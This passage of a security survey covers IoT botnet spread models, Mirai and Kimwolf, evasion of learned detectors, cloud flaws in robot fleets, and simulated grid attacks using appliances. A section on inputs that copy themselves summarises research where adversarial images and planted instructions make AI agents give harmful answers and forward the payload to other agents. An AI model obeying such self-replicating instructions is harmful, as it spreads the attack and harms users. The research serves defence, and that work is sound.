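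In the simulation, 83% of these attacks reversed the decision. This figure counts only the rounds in which the attacker struck. If the attacker struck in a tenth of the rounds, about 8% of all decisions would be wrong. The paper doesn't report how often the attacker struck, and its sensor readings were computer-generated random numbers, so the result demonstrates the idea but is not an estimate for real factories.

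Combining sensor readings by their median instead of their average can limit the harm from compromised sensors. Suppose 12 honest sensors report 20 °C and eight compromised ones report 100 °C. The average is 52 °C, but the median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is still 20 °C. As long as fewer than half the sensors are compromised, extreme values can't move the median outside the range of the honest readings.

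That protection is weaker when honest sensors disagree, and Luo and colleagues' attacker strikes at those times. Suppose the central computer takes a majority vote among 20 sensors, and each honest sensor is right 90% of the time, independently of the others. If four sensors are compromised and all vote for the wrong answer, the vote is wrong or tied only 0.3% of the time. If eight are compromised, at least 11 of the 12 honest sensors must be right for the correct answer to win, and the vote is wrong or tied 34% of the time.

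Giving less weight to sensors that have been wrong before would not help much against compromised sensors that usually report correctly. Luo and colleagues suggest hiding the joint decisions, so that the attacker can't learn to predict them, and looking for groups of sensors that act together, but they tested neither idea. Any voting rule also works only if most sensors are uncompromised. If all 20 are the same product, an attacker who can compromise eight through a shared flaw can probably compromise the rest, so using different makes may protect the decision better than improving the voting rule.

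### A detector for each stage of an intrusion

Intrusions usually have several stages, and an attacker who evades detection at one may be caught at the next. Huang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *ARIoTEDef*, built a system with separate detectors for scanning, infection and the final action, such as a flood. When the system detects the final action, a second model searches earlier events for the likely infection. The system then retrains the infection detector on what it found, which is too late to protect the first device but can protect the next one.

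In tests with recorded Mirai traffic, one round of retraining raised the infection detector's F1 score from 0.31 to 0.87. The F1 score combines the share of infections caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers then simulated a white-box attacker who altered the infection traffic again after every round. The table shows the results after retraining, averaged over three runs.

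| Rounds of retraining | Altered infections caught | Unaltered infections caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 82% |
| 20 | 65% | 76% | 61% |
| 40 | 71% | 72% | 54% |
| 80 | 82% | 82% | 58% |

Retraining on altered samples helped, but it also increased false alarms. The detector wrongly flagged 28 of 3,915 harmless traffic windows before retraining and an average of 193 after 80 rounds. The attacker altered the same 318 infections each time, so the detector may have partly learned those particular cases. After 80 rounds, the counts for altered and unaltered infections are identical in all three runs. Either the alterations no longer made any difference, or one set of results appears twice in the paper.

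The attacks changed features directly, without checking that matching packets could exist, so they were probably stronger than real attacks would be. But they still almost never fooled the detector for the final action. This result is the best argument for guarding each stage separately, since an attacker who gets in undetected still has to send the flood.

### Whether real botnets do this

None of these studies documents a botnet that altered its traffic or files to exploit a learned detector's weaknesses. The closest evidence of criminal use comes from Pashamokhtari and colleagues, who cite a McAfee report that a few malware families got past machine-learning engines in 2018. They don't say whether the malware infected connected devices or how it escaped detection.

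This is weak evidence that it never happens. The researchers were testing their own attacks, not investigating criminals, and an attack that fools a detector triggers no alarm to investigate.

Botnet operators may have little need for adversarial attacks on learned detectors. An attacker who uses a default password to enter an unmonitored network has no detector to evade. Where there is a detector, simpler tricks may be enough, such as spreading password guesses over many machines so that none of them stands out. Huang, Lee and colleagues' infection detector missed 60% of undisguised infections before it was retrained.

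## How a compromise spreads from device to device

Attackers can't break into hundreds of thousands of devices by hand. Some botnets grow because each compromised device helps find more victims. This growth starts slowly and accelerates, so early repairs can stop it. Other botnets grow because the attacker controls something all the devices depend on, such as the factory that installs their software or the cloud service that sends them commands. An attack through a shared service can reach a whole fleet within minutes, but one company can often block it for every device.

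### A model of the spread

A standard model of infectious disease also describes growth from device to device. Let N be the number of devices with a particular flaw, I the number already infected, and b the number of new victims that one infected device finds per hour while nearly all the others are still clean. Then

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N).

The term in brackets is the share of vulnerable devices that are not yet infected. It is close to 1 at first, so the number of infected devices doubles about every 0.693/b hours. Later, infected devices mostly reach devices that are already infected, and growth stops as I approaches N.

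Mirai, a botnet of cameras, video recorders and routers that appeared in 2016, provides a value for b. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, put its initial doubling time at 75 minutes, or 1.25 hours, which makes b about 0.5545 per hour. At that rate, one infected device finds a new victim every 1.8 hours. Suppose that 600,000 devices are vulnerable and 1,000 are infected at the start (I₀). The time until half are infected is

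t = (1/b) × ln((N − I₀)/I₀) = ln(599)/0.5545 ≈ 11.5 hours.

Four hours later the share is 90%. A defender who notices the outbreak when it has reached 1% of the devices has a little over eight hours before it reaches half.

The real Mirai spread faster than the model at first, but its growth slowed much earlier. It infected 834 devices in the first minute and 11,000 within ten minutes, probably because a two-hour scan from a single rented server had already found the first victims. After 20 hours, Antonakakis and colleagues counted 64,500 infected devices, compared with about 99% of 600,000 in the model. They suggest several possible reasons for the slowdown, including slow devices and a bottleneck in the servers that installed the malware.

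The figure of 600,000 is Mirai's brief peak in late November 2016, after one version started to exploit a new flaw in routers, not a count of vulnerable devices. In September the botnet had levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 devices. The model is therefore more useful for comparing situations than for predicting when a particular outbreak will reach a certain size.

### Restarts and the threshold

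Mirai ran only in a device's working memory, so a restart removed it. The device kept its default password, however, and could catch the infection again. If a share g of the infected devices restart each hour, the equation becomes

dI/dt = bI(1 − I/N) − gI.

Early in an outbreak, each infected device infects b others an hour, and a share g of infected devices stops spreading the infection each hour. The outbreak grows only if b/g is greater than 1. Below 1, it dies out, however many devices are vulnerable. To stop an outbreak with Mirai's b, owners would have to restart infected devices within 1.8 hours on average, and they rarely restart cameras that quickly.

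Above the threshold, the number of infected devices settles at N(1 − g/b). If infected devices restart every ten hours on average, g is 0.1 and the outbreak still settles at 82% of N, or about 492,000 devices. Restarts alone therefore do little to contain a fast-spreading infection. Also changing the password or closing the flaw does more, because it permanently removes the device from N.

### Splitting the fleet into different kinds

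Mirai's b depended on how often a random guess at an internet address found a vulnerable device. Mirai chose from about 3.95 billion addresses, so with 600,000 vulnerable devices, roughly one address in 6,600 belonged to one. It then tried ten logins picked at random from a list of 62, so against a device that used one of the 62, it succeeded about one time in six. An infected device therefore needed about 41,000 probes per victim, and to find a victim every 1.8 hours it would have to send about six probes a second.

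This is close to the estimate by Antonakakis and colleagues that most infected devices sent less than 250 bytes of probes per second, which is about six of the smallest possible packets. The agreement is partly luck, since nobody knows the true number of vulnerable devices.

If fewer devices are vulnerable, more of a random scanner's probes miss, so b falls in proportion to N. If the 600,000 devices were split equally among K kinds and only one kind had the flaw, the infection could reach only N/K devices and would take K times as long to double. Each case in the table starts with 1,000 infected devices. Only the last column assumes that devices restart, on average every ten hours.

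| Kinds of device (K) | Vulnerable devices | Initial doubling time | Time until half are infected | Level at which the outbreak settles with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600,000 | 1.25 hours | 11.5 hours | 492,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 2.5 hours | 20.6 hours | 192,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 5 hours | 36.1 hours | 42,000 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 7.5 hours | 49.7 hours | 0 |

With six kinds of device in the fleet, the average infected device restarts before it can infect another, so the outbreak dies out. The same restarts had little effect in a uniform fleet.

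Splitting a fleet among different brands helps less against attackers who don't scan at random. An attacker with a list of vulnerable addresses wastes few probes, so the split limits how far the attack reaches but doesn't slow it down much. Different brands can also share much the same weakness. Antonakakis and colleagues linked the passwords in Mirai's various versions to 84 devices or vendors.

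### Scanning the internet

Mirai spread automatically. An infected device scanned for other devices and reported each successful login to a server. A separate program then logged in to the reported device and installed the version of the malware that suited its processor.

Mirai's source code became public on 30 September 2016, and competing operators soon adapted it. By the following February, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of control servers that shared no infrastructure. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites a count of 116 branches among more than 21,000 samples. One of the largest descendants, Aisuru, has been active since August 2024 and began with Linux devices.

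Most attempted attacks still use the old methods. Help Net Security's *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* reports figures from the security firm Zscaler, which blocked more than 7.4 million malware transactions involving connected devices between September 2025 and August 2026. Routers and cameras accounted for over 93% of the attacks aimed at particular devices. Command injection was the most common technique, and the oldest flaw attackers tried to exploit was 13 years old.

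Mirai made up 92.9% of the unique malware programs that Zscaler saw. A year earlier, Zscaler had attributed 75% of malicious programs for connected devices to the Mirai, Mozi and Gafgyt families combined. The two figures may not be comparable, and neither measures infections. Anyone can slightly alter Mirai's public code to produce another "unique" program, so the 92.9% probably overstates Mirai's share of attacks. The figures also come from the networks of Zscaler's customers, mostly businesses, and may not represent home networks well.

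### Through rented home connections

A home router normally discards incoming connections that no device inside the home has requested. A scanner like Mirai's therefore cannot find a camera or TV box behind the router, even one with no password, and many cheap devices have been safe only for this reason.

Kimwolf, a botnet by Aisuru's operators that mainly infects Android TV boxes, bypassed home routers through residential proxy networks. These networks rent out household internet connections so that customers' traffic appears to come from a home. The software that relays this traffic runs inside the home, often on a TV box or hidden in a phone app. Krebs on Security (2026) mentions games and VPN apps whose users often gave no meaningful consent.

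Some proxy companies failed to stop customers from sending requests to other devices on the same home network. An attacker could rent a connection and search that network for TV boxes. *Kimwolf v7*, an analysis by Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, explains that some boxes ship with a maintenance interface switched on and no password required. The attacker could use this interface to install the malware.

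Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* estimates that Kimwolf grew this way to at least 2 million devices over several months. The company warned 11 leading proxy providers in December 2025 and found that all had the problem to some degree, according to SecurityWeek. One, IPIDEA, released a fix later that month.

Businesses were exposed in the same way. *Kimwolf Howls from Inside the Enterprise* found that nearly 25% of Infoblox's cloud security customers had queried Kimwolf's domains. The queries suggest that proxy software was running somewhere on those customers' networks, perhaps on an employee's phone, but not that Kimwolf had infected a quarter of the customers.

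The growth model needs a change for Kimwolf. In the version that Unit 42 found in February 2026, the operators had removed all the code for scanning and breaking in, and separate programs outside the botnet now do the infecting. If those programs infect r devices an hour at first, then

dI/dt = r(1 − I/N) − gI.

New infections no longer depend on I, so the threshold disappears. If N is 600,000, r is 10,000 and g is 0.1, the botnet settles at about 86,000 devices. If owners clean their devices twice as fast, it shrinks to about 46,000, but defenders can end it only by stopping the outside programs or closing the proxy route. In practice, infected devices may still help the botnet spread a little, because Kimwolf's operators also sell their connections as proxies, and each proxy is a possible way into the network around it.

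Other operators copied the method. The Hacker News reports that two more botnets, JackSkid and Mossad, used the same proxy weakness, and that JackSkid averaged over 150,000 victims a day in early March 2026. The U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* reports that on 19 March a court-authorised operation disrupted the control servers of Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Officials estimated that the four botnets had infected at least 3 million devices.

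Such totals are rough. Help Net Security's *Authorities disrupt four IoT botnets behind record DDoS attacks* gives a range of one to four million for Aisuru and Kimwolf alone. Internet providers often change a home's IP address, so one device can appear many times in a count of addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues saw Mirai's probes come from 55.4 million addresses over seven months, although the botnet never had many more than 600,000 devices at once.

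### Infected before sale

An attacker who gets malware into a product at the factory doesn't need it to spread, because every device is already infected on the day the product goes on sale (I = N in the model).

X.CPE, a botnet that Google and several partners disrupted in 2026, had infected more than 1.3 million set-top boxes. In *Botnet snares 41K SA TVs*, Redelinghuys (2026) describes malware hidden in the firmware and designed to pass pre-release security checks. The malware was used to sell the owners' bandwidth, commit advertising fraud and install further backdoors. Redelinghuys is an executive at TrendAI, one of the companies involved in the disruption, so his account of its success isn't independent.

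Google, which led the operation, also expects it to cut criminals off from at least 10 million other compromised devices, because X.CPE's partners used the same control servers for malware they distributed in other ways.

Badbox 2.0 is another case like X.CPE. Krebs on Security describes it as a large group of Android TV boxes that came with proxy malware already installed. Synthient found that many of the TV boxes in Kimwolf were also infected when their owners bought them. A strong password can't prevent this, and a factory reset may restore the infected software.

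### From neighbour to neighbour by radio

Devices with short-range radio can infect each other without the internet. Each can reach only nearby devices, so an infection spreads across a city only if the devices are close enough together.

In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues worked out how a compromise could spread from one Philips Hue smart lamp to another. The lamps communicate by ZigBee, a low-power radio system. A flaw let the researchers take over a lamp from much further away than its designers intended. They could then install their own software because every lamp accepted updates protected by the same secret key, which they recovered by measuring a lamp's power use.

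For randomly placed devices, an infection can cross a large area only if each device has on average about 4.5 others within range. If the area is A and the range is R, the critical number of devices is

4.5 × A/(πR²).

Paris covers about 105 square kilometres. At a range of 100 metres, the critical number for an outbreak across the city is about 15,000 lamps, which the researchers thought Paris had almost certainly passed. At 10 metres, it would be 1.5 million. The researchers took over real lamps from a car and from a drone, but they only calculated the outbreak across Paris. Philips fixed the range flaw before they published.

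Robots have since had similar flaws. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw in Unitree's robots. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the US flaw database, says that two robot dog models and two humanoid models share the vulnerable firmware. That firmware also contained the encryption keys, so one attack worked on all four models. The researchers called the flaw wormable, meaning that an infected robot could compromise the next without human help. However, IEEE RAS quotes Makris as saying that their published demonstration only restarted a robot. Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes.

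In August 2026, Olivier Laflamme had one Unitree G1 EDU robot attack another automatically. The Russian magazine Хакер, in *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026), reports that he reproduced the security flaws on four robots but tested the spread between only two, which were in the same room. The attack needed a secret key for each new robot, but Unitree's cloud service supplied these keys to anyone with an account, without checking who owned the robot.

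The Hacker News explains that Unitree added that check in July, before Laflamme published, and that his demonstration no longer works. Although the worm travels by radio, it depended on a server, so Unitree could stop it without changing the robots themselves. An attacker who already has a robot's key could still use the other flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new firmware on 1 September that reportedly blocks the rest of the attack, though Laflamme hasn't checked it.

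Robots are also still too rare for an outbreak to spread across a city. Even if Paris had 50,000 of them, Bluetooth would need a range of about 55 metres to connect them, which is hard to achieve through walls. But in a warehouse or laboratory with dozens of robots, as Security Affairs points out, every robot may be in range of several others. The formula also assumes devices stay where they are, but someone can carry an infected robot to another building.

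### One cloud service for the whole fleet

In July 2026, a researcher known as tokay0 published details of a flaw in Shark's robot vacuum cleaners. Each vacuum has a digital certificate that proves its identity to the maker's cloud service. *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the service didn't restrict each certificate to its own device. Someone who copied one vacuum's certificate could therefore send commands to others in the same cloud region, and those vacuums would run them with full privileges.

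In 24 hours, tokay0 saw 1,517,605 serial numbers in one region, and 673,816 of those devices (44%) answered a test message. He took control only of vacuums he had bought himself, so the larger numbers estimate how many devices were exposed, not how many were compromised. SharkNinja, the maker, says it has fixed the flaw, and Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had exploited it.

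Compromised devices don't infect others in such an attack, so it has no doubling time. An attacker who could send 1,000 commands a second would need about 11 minutes to reach all 673,816 devices, whereas the Mirai example took 11.5 hours to reach 300,000. Restarts hardly matter, because the attacker can send the command again. But the repair is just as quick, because SharkNinja changed the permissions on its own service and owners didn't need to install anything.

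A similar flaw in the service for DJI's Romo vacuums exposed about 6,700 of them before DJI fixed it in early 2026. A talk on Unitree's robots, hosted by the Chaos Computer Club in Hamburg, described a cloud flaw with a comparable reach.

Attackers can also misuse updates, which run on a device with the maker's full authority. How far a malicious update spreads depends on what the attacker has obtained. *ECOVACS DEEBOT Vacuum and Base Station (Update A)*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes flaws that could let an attacker send malicious updates to Ecovacs vacuums. One flaw is that the Wi-Fi password between each vacuum and its base station depends on the serial number, which gives an attacker a way into one home at a time. An attacker who controlled the server that sends updates to every device, or a key that every device trusts, could compromise the whole fleet.

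### Inputs that copy themselves

All these routes spread a program that runs on the device. Researchers have also made adversarial inputs that spread by themselves among AI agents that exchange messages. These inputs leave the agents' software intact, so the agents are, in effect, deceived rather than compromised.

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents that all ran LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads both text and images. In each round, the agents chatted in random pairs. One agent in each pair chose an image from its memory and sent it with a question, and the other stored the image. The researchers placed a single adversarial image in one agent's memory. They had designed it to make an agent give harmful answers and choose that same image for its next chat. Nearly all the agents were infected after about 30 rounds.

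Their equation for the infected share c is almost the same as the one for Mirai:

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Here β is the chance that an infected agent passes the image on successfully, and γ is the chance that an infected agent recovers. The 2 appears because only half of the agents send an image in each round. The infection dies out if β is no greater than 2γ, so a defence doesn't have to stop every copy.

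The simulation favoured the attacker. Every agent ran the same model, the researchers had white-box access to it, and the agents forwarded images to random partners without anyone looking at them. If a fleet of assistants used several different models, the image would have to work against each of them, and β would probably fall.

Text can spread in the same way. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote instructions that made an email assistant copy those instructions into its own messages. When another assistant read such a message, it did the same. They tested this on assistants they had built. In *Prompt Infection* (2024), Lee and Tiwari found that instructions could also spread among agents that didn't share all their messages, again in laboratory systems.

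Most connected devices today couldn't pass an adversarial input on to other devices. A doorbell camera's model turns an image into a score, and the score doesn't contain the pattern that caused it. Even if the camera sends the image to its owner's phone, no other camera receives it. An input can copy itself from device to device only if a model repeats or forwards it to other models that will act on it. Home assistants that read messages and robots that talk to each other could do this if their makers let them exchange text or images freely.

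### Cheaper malware and cheaper flaws

AI tools could help attackers write malware and find new flaws, and the evidence for the two is different.

TuxBot, botnet software that Unit 42 analysed in 2026, shows how a language model can help someone write malware and the limits of that help. Its developer used a model to write much of the code, and the source files still contained the model's reasoning and a safety disclaimer. The software could guess passwords from a list of 1,496 logins, control infected devices and flood targets with traffic. It also included attacks on known flaws in more than 30 families of device, but almost none of them worked. Some were complete, but no other part of the program ran them.

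Unit 42 judged that about 70% of the software worked and traced most of the bugs to the AI-written code. The working parts were largely those that Mirai had shown to be sufficient ten years earlier. The analysts repaired several broken features with a few prompts to a language model, so the errors offer little lasting protection. The version they recovered was also still in development, and the operators may have a better one. According to The Hacker News, a single developer appears to have written the software. If so, one person with an AI tool produced, but did not test, something that might otherwise have taken a team.

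AI has advanced most at finding flaws. In results Anthropic published on 2 December 2026, its Claude models found 11 of 21 historical bugs when researchers pointed them at the code without hints. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the models also found new flaws, including more than a hundred in one component of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many connected devices use. That component checks small programs before the kernel runs them, and many cheap devices may not use it. The programs the models searched also mostly had public source code, whereas an attacker usually has to extract a camera's software first.

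If AI makes flaws cheaper to find, having many kinds of device could protect a fleet less. Suppose that finding a usable flaw costs $100,000. That is 10 cents per device in a fleet of a million, but $50 per device for a product with 2,000 units, which few criminals would bother to attack. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the small product costs 50 cents per device and may be worth attacking. An attacker who can afford a flaw in each of the K kinds can again compromise the whole fleet. Makers of rare devices therefore probably have more to lose from cheaper flaw-finding than makers whose products were already worth attacking, though these figures are only illustrative.

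Robots may be an early test of how a compromise spreads between devices. A group linked to the DEF CON conference released a database of robot flaws. Of 255 flaws specific to robots, an attacker could exploit 167 (65.5%) over a network without a login or any action by the user. A worm needs these conditions to spread, although not every such flaw gives an attacker enough control to spread one.

So far, criminals have had little need for new flaws, because default passwords and old bugs still work on millions of devices. Many of these devices no longer get updates from their makers. AI also helps defenders find flaws, but a fix is useful only if the device can install it.

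### No known botnet relied on a deceived model

No known botnet has depended on deceiving an embedded model. Mirai and its descendants used weak passwords and ordinary software flaws. Kimwolf used open maintenance interfaces behind badly secured proxies, and X.CPE came preinstalled on the device.

The evidence that botnets don't break into devices by fooling their AI models is stronger than the evidence that criminals don't evade machine-learning traffic detectors. Successful evasion may leave no trace, but a botnet has to put a program on each device, and researchers have analyzed thousands of these programs. If one of them had broken in by fooling a camera's model, they would probably have found the code that did it.

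Fooling a person detector produces a wrong score, which can't install software or contact the next device. Fooling a model can help an infection spread only if the device lets the model run commands, as Unitree's robot did. The spoken-sentence attack on that robot came closest to combining the two kinds of attack across a fleet, but the access to other robots came from the flaw in Unitree's cloud service.

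## What an attacker could do with many devices at once

An attacker using cameras to flood a target with internet traffic needs only their internet connections. Hiding a burglar depends on what the camera sees, and disturbing a power grid requires appliances that draw or supply a lot of electricity. Criminals and spies have already used devices' internet connections to cause harm on a large scale. The evidence for harms that depend on sensing, movement or power comes mostly from simulations and tests on a few devices.

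In the table, "observed" means attackers have used the attack on real victims, "demonstrated" means researchers have carried it out on real equipment, and "modelled" means researchers have only calculated or simulated it.

| Harm | What the attacker needs from the devices | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic floods | Network connection | Observed |
| Hiding behind home connections | Network connection | Observed |
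| Searching for targets to break into | Network connection | Observed |
| Hiding a person from several cameras | A shared model | Demonstrated camera by camera; modelled for a fleet |
| Moving robots or vehicles together | Control of their motors | Demonstrated on a few robots; modelled for a fleet |
| Blackout by switching appliances | High-power appliances in one region | Modelled |
| Disturbing a grid through solar equipment | Control of the equipment's output | Disruption observed in Poland; grid failure modelled |

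### Traffic floods

In a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, many devices send one victim enough traffic to overload its connection or servers. The largest reported attack reached 31.4 terabits per second in November 2025. *Record-breaking 31.4 Tbps DDoS attack hits in November 2025, stopped by Cloudflare* (Paganini, 2026) links it to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, automatically blocked the 35-second attack.

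Each device contributes little to such a flood. If the two botnets had between one and four million devices and all of them took part, each device sent 8 to 31 megabits per second, which many home connections can manage. Cloudflare (2026), in its threat report for the first half of the year, estimates that 100 megabits per second can overwhelm a server or website, and that 100 gigabits per second can knock most unprotected data centres offline. At those rates, 4 to 13 devices could overwhelm a server or website, and roughly 3,200 to 12,700 could knock most unprotected data centres offline.

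A botnet of millions of devices is therefore much larger than most attacks require, and its operators can sell access to many customers. Help Net Security reports that Aisuru issued more than 200,000 attack commands and JackSkid more than 90,000. Some attackers demanded money from victims, and some victims reported losses and repair costs of tens of thousands of dollars. The floods also hit addresses on the US Defense Department's network.

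Very large networks can absorb even the record flood, which would use about 6% of Cloudflare's current capacity of 500 terabits per second. Cloudflare (2026) warns in its annual threat report that a flood of this size exceeds most organisations' capacity. Cloudflare sells flood protection, but the shortfall is so large that its commercial interest hardly matters here.

It is less clear how much the police action of March 2026 against four large botnets helped. Cloudflare (2026) counted 251 floods above one terabit per second in the third quarter, down from 805 in the second, and suggests that the police action may be the reason. But the number had risen from 130 to 805 in the quarter right after the action. Some of those floods may not have come mainly from infected devices, because attackers were also using more reflection through other people's servers. Botnets are still active. Traffic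 that Cloudflare classified as Mirai's came to 57 petabytes in August, about a fifth of all the flood traffic it blocked at the network level that quarter.

### Home connections as cover

An infected device also lets an attacker send traffic from a household's internet address. A website can block a data centre that sends it thousands of suspicious logins, but blocking household addresses may shut out its own customers. This is why Kimwolf's operators can sell their victims' connections as proxies. The target of the abuse sees only the device owner's address, and the owner may not notice anything.

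State-linked groups also use compromised devices as cover. Lumen's *Expanded JDY IoT and SOHO botnet enables rapid vulnerability exploitation*, published in June 2026, describes JDY, a botnet of routers, cameras and other small devices that the company connects to Chinese state-backed groups, including Volt Typhoon. JDY grew from about 650 devices in January 2024 to more than 1,500, most of them in the United States. Its malware scans targets to learn which services and software they run, but doesn't break into them. Most of the addresses it scanned were on networks of the US military and associated organisations. JDY scanned more of Fortinet's network equipment just after a flaw in it became public, when many owners had probably not yet installed the fix.

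At the rates above, 1,500 devices could produce a flood of only 12 to 47 gigabits per second, a tiny fraction of the record. But they are more than enough for a discreet search. If they divide 1.5 million addresses among them, each device contacts only 1,000, from what looks like an ordinary American home. Filters that block foreign addresses or known scanners will miss most of this traffic.

Lumen observed the scanning, but it infers that intruders used the results, partly from the timing and choice of targets and partly from JDY's history. JDY was once part of KV-botnet, which Volt Typhoon and other groups used for espionage against US critical infrastructure. The evidence that JDY looked for military targets is therefore more direct than the evidence about infrastructure.

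### When several cameras fail together

People often install extra cameras in case one misses something. Suppose three cameras watch a gate and each misses one intruder in ten. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss the same intruder is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if the cameras run the same model and one pattern deceives all three, they can all miss the same one intruder in ten. The second and third cameras then add no protection, and testing each camera separately would not reveal this because its own miss rate is unchanged.

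Real cameras will usually be somewhere in between. Let s be the share of intrusions in which a common cause deceives every camera, and let u be each camera's independent chance of a miss the rest of the time. The chance that all n cameras miss is

s + (1 − s)uⁿ.

If s is 0.01 and u is 0.091, each camera still misses one intruder in ten, and only a tenth of its misses have a common cause.

| Cameras | All misses independent | A tenth of misses shared | All misses shared |
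|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% | 10% |

Even this small overlap makes it about eleven times as likely that all three cameras will miss. Adding two more cameras barely lowers that probability, which cannot fall below s however many identical cameras are used.

A burglar who has tested a pattern on their own copy of the camera can succeed much more often than one time in ten. A pattern that hides them from one camera 90% of the time would hide them from all three 73% of the time even if the cameras failed independently, and 90% of the time if they failed together. Shared models therefore make the most difference when the pattern is unreliable, because at least one of three independent cameras would almost always detect the burglar.

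Laboratory evidence that devices fail together is strong only when they receive identical inputs. Three cameras at a gate see the intruder from different angles, so a pattern that faces one may be edge-on to another. The test of printed patches on six cameras doesn't show whether one pattern can defeat them all at once, because the researchers scored each camera separately and didn't measure how often one person stayed hidden from all six.

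### Fleets of vehicles and robots

Shared failures don't necessarily raise the average number of failures in a fleet, but they make many devices fail at the same time. In a hypothetical fleet of 100 warehouse robots, each robot fails to recognise an obstacle and has to stop on one day in a hundred. If the failures are independent, about one robot stops per day, and six or more stop on the same day only about once in five years. If the failures are completely shared, all 100 robots stop together on one day in a hundred and none stop on the other days. The average is one a day in both cases, but a repair team that can handle one stopped robot may be unable to handle 100 at once.

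If a robot's person detector and the overhead safety camera that backs it up use a model from the same supplier, clothing that hides a worker from one may also hide them from the other. A sensor that works differently, such as a bumper that stops the robot on contact, wouldn't share that weakness.

A deceptive road sign affects cars one after another. If one car misreads the sign, the next car of the same model may well make the same mistake in the same light. But most sign attacks failed when researchers tried them on commercial cars, and the harm from one sign misleading a whole fleet has so far only been modelled.

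An attacker who wants to move many machines at once would do better to compromise them than to fool their AI with adversarial inputs. Researchers have taken over a few robots and found cloud flaws that exposed whole fleets, but nobody has moved a large fleet without its owners' permission. The possible harm would also depend on the product, since a vacuum cleaner can't hit a person with much force.

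### Switching appliances to disturb the power grid

Power engineers plan large grids under the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one of its N components, such as a power station or a transmission line. The rule doesn't cover trouble in thousands of places at once, which a botnet could cause.

Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. If demand suddenly jumps, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency drops below its normal 50 or 60 hertz. If it drops too far, generators disconnect to prevent damage, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload a line. When that line disconnects, its power moves to other lines, which may then overload too.

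Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018), in *BlackIoT*, simulated an attacker who switches on many internet-connected air conditioners or water heaters together. They assumed the attacker already controlled the devices and that all of them were in one grid's area. On a small test grid, 90,000 one-kilowatt air conditioners were enough to disconnect every generator. On a model of the Polish grid at its 2008 summer peak, 210,000 air conditioners raised demand by 1% and started a chain of line failures that cut off 86% of demand. The same 1% rise caused no outage on the 2004 version of that grid, where fewer lines were close to their limits.

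Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that these simulations left out much of the grid's protection. Most importantly, the simulations omitted load shedding, in which the grid automatically cuts off some customers when the frequency falls so the generators can keep running. On the same small test grid, a 15% rise in demand shut everything down without load shedding, but with it the grid cut off 15% of demand and stabilised. They also objected that the *BlackIoT* simulations disconnected overloaded lines at once, whereas real equipment waits longer when the overload is smaller.

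"Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy" casts doubt on the finding that a 1% rise in demand could collapse the Polish grid. The Texas grid, for example, keeps 2,700 megawatts in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. A grid that collapses after a 1% rise probably doesn't meet the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after losing any single component. In the paper's simulation of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes (points where lines meet), even an attack using 24 million air conditioners caused no complete blackout.

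This is reassuring about blackouts but less so about outages. In their simulation, an attack with 8.2 million air conditioners made the grid cut off 5% of its demand, over 4,000 megawatts, so many customers would have lost power. Their conclusion also depends on protective equipment working as intended and on the attacker's devices being spread evenly across the grid.

*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022), which shares an author with the 2019 reply, also found in simulations that evenly spread attacks rarely succeed. But an attacker who switched on devices only at the weakest nodes blacked out a model of the New England grid in up to 91% of attempts. Distant generators couldn't deliver enough power to the affected area, and load shedding cut demand evenly across the grid instead of where the shortage was.

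The attacker in this model has 150,000 devices of three kilowatts each, or about 3,850 at each of 39 nodes. An attack on three nodes would switch on only about 11,500 of them, but the attacker needs the rest because the weakest nodes change during the day. The attacker also needs a map of the grid and fresh data on supply and demand, and may have to wait about three hours for a good moment. Errors averaging 5% in the supply and demand data made the better version of the attack about 26% less effective. The attack succeeded far less often when the researchers changed load shedding to cut demand first where the voltage was falling fastest.

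The 2019 study tested a simple attack on a large, realistic grid, while the 2022 study tested a clever attack on a small one. Testing a clever attack on a realistic grid would settle more of the dispute.

Other estimates vary as widely. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an earlier calculation that an attacker must control 2 to 3.5 times as much power as a grid's fast frequency reserve to shift the frequency by one hertz, but treats this as only a rough guide. For a European reserve of 4,500 megawatts, that would mean controlling 9 to 16 million one-kilowatt air conditioners. *Graph-based Impact Analysis of Cyber-Attacks on Behind-the-Meter Infrastructure* (2025) simulated an attacker with access to one manufacturer's home devices and found no dangerous grid conditions, although its benchmark grids tolerate voltage changes unusually well. Route Fifty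 (2019) reported that a US energy laboratory official considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely.

### Solar inverters

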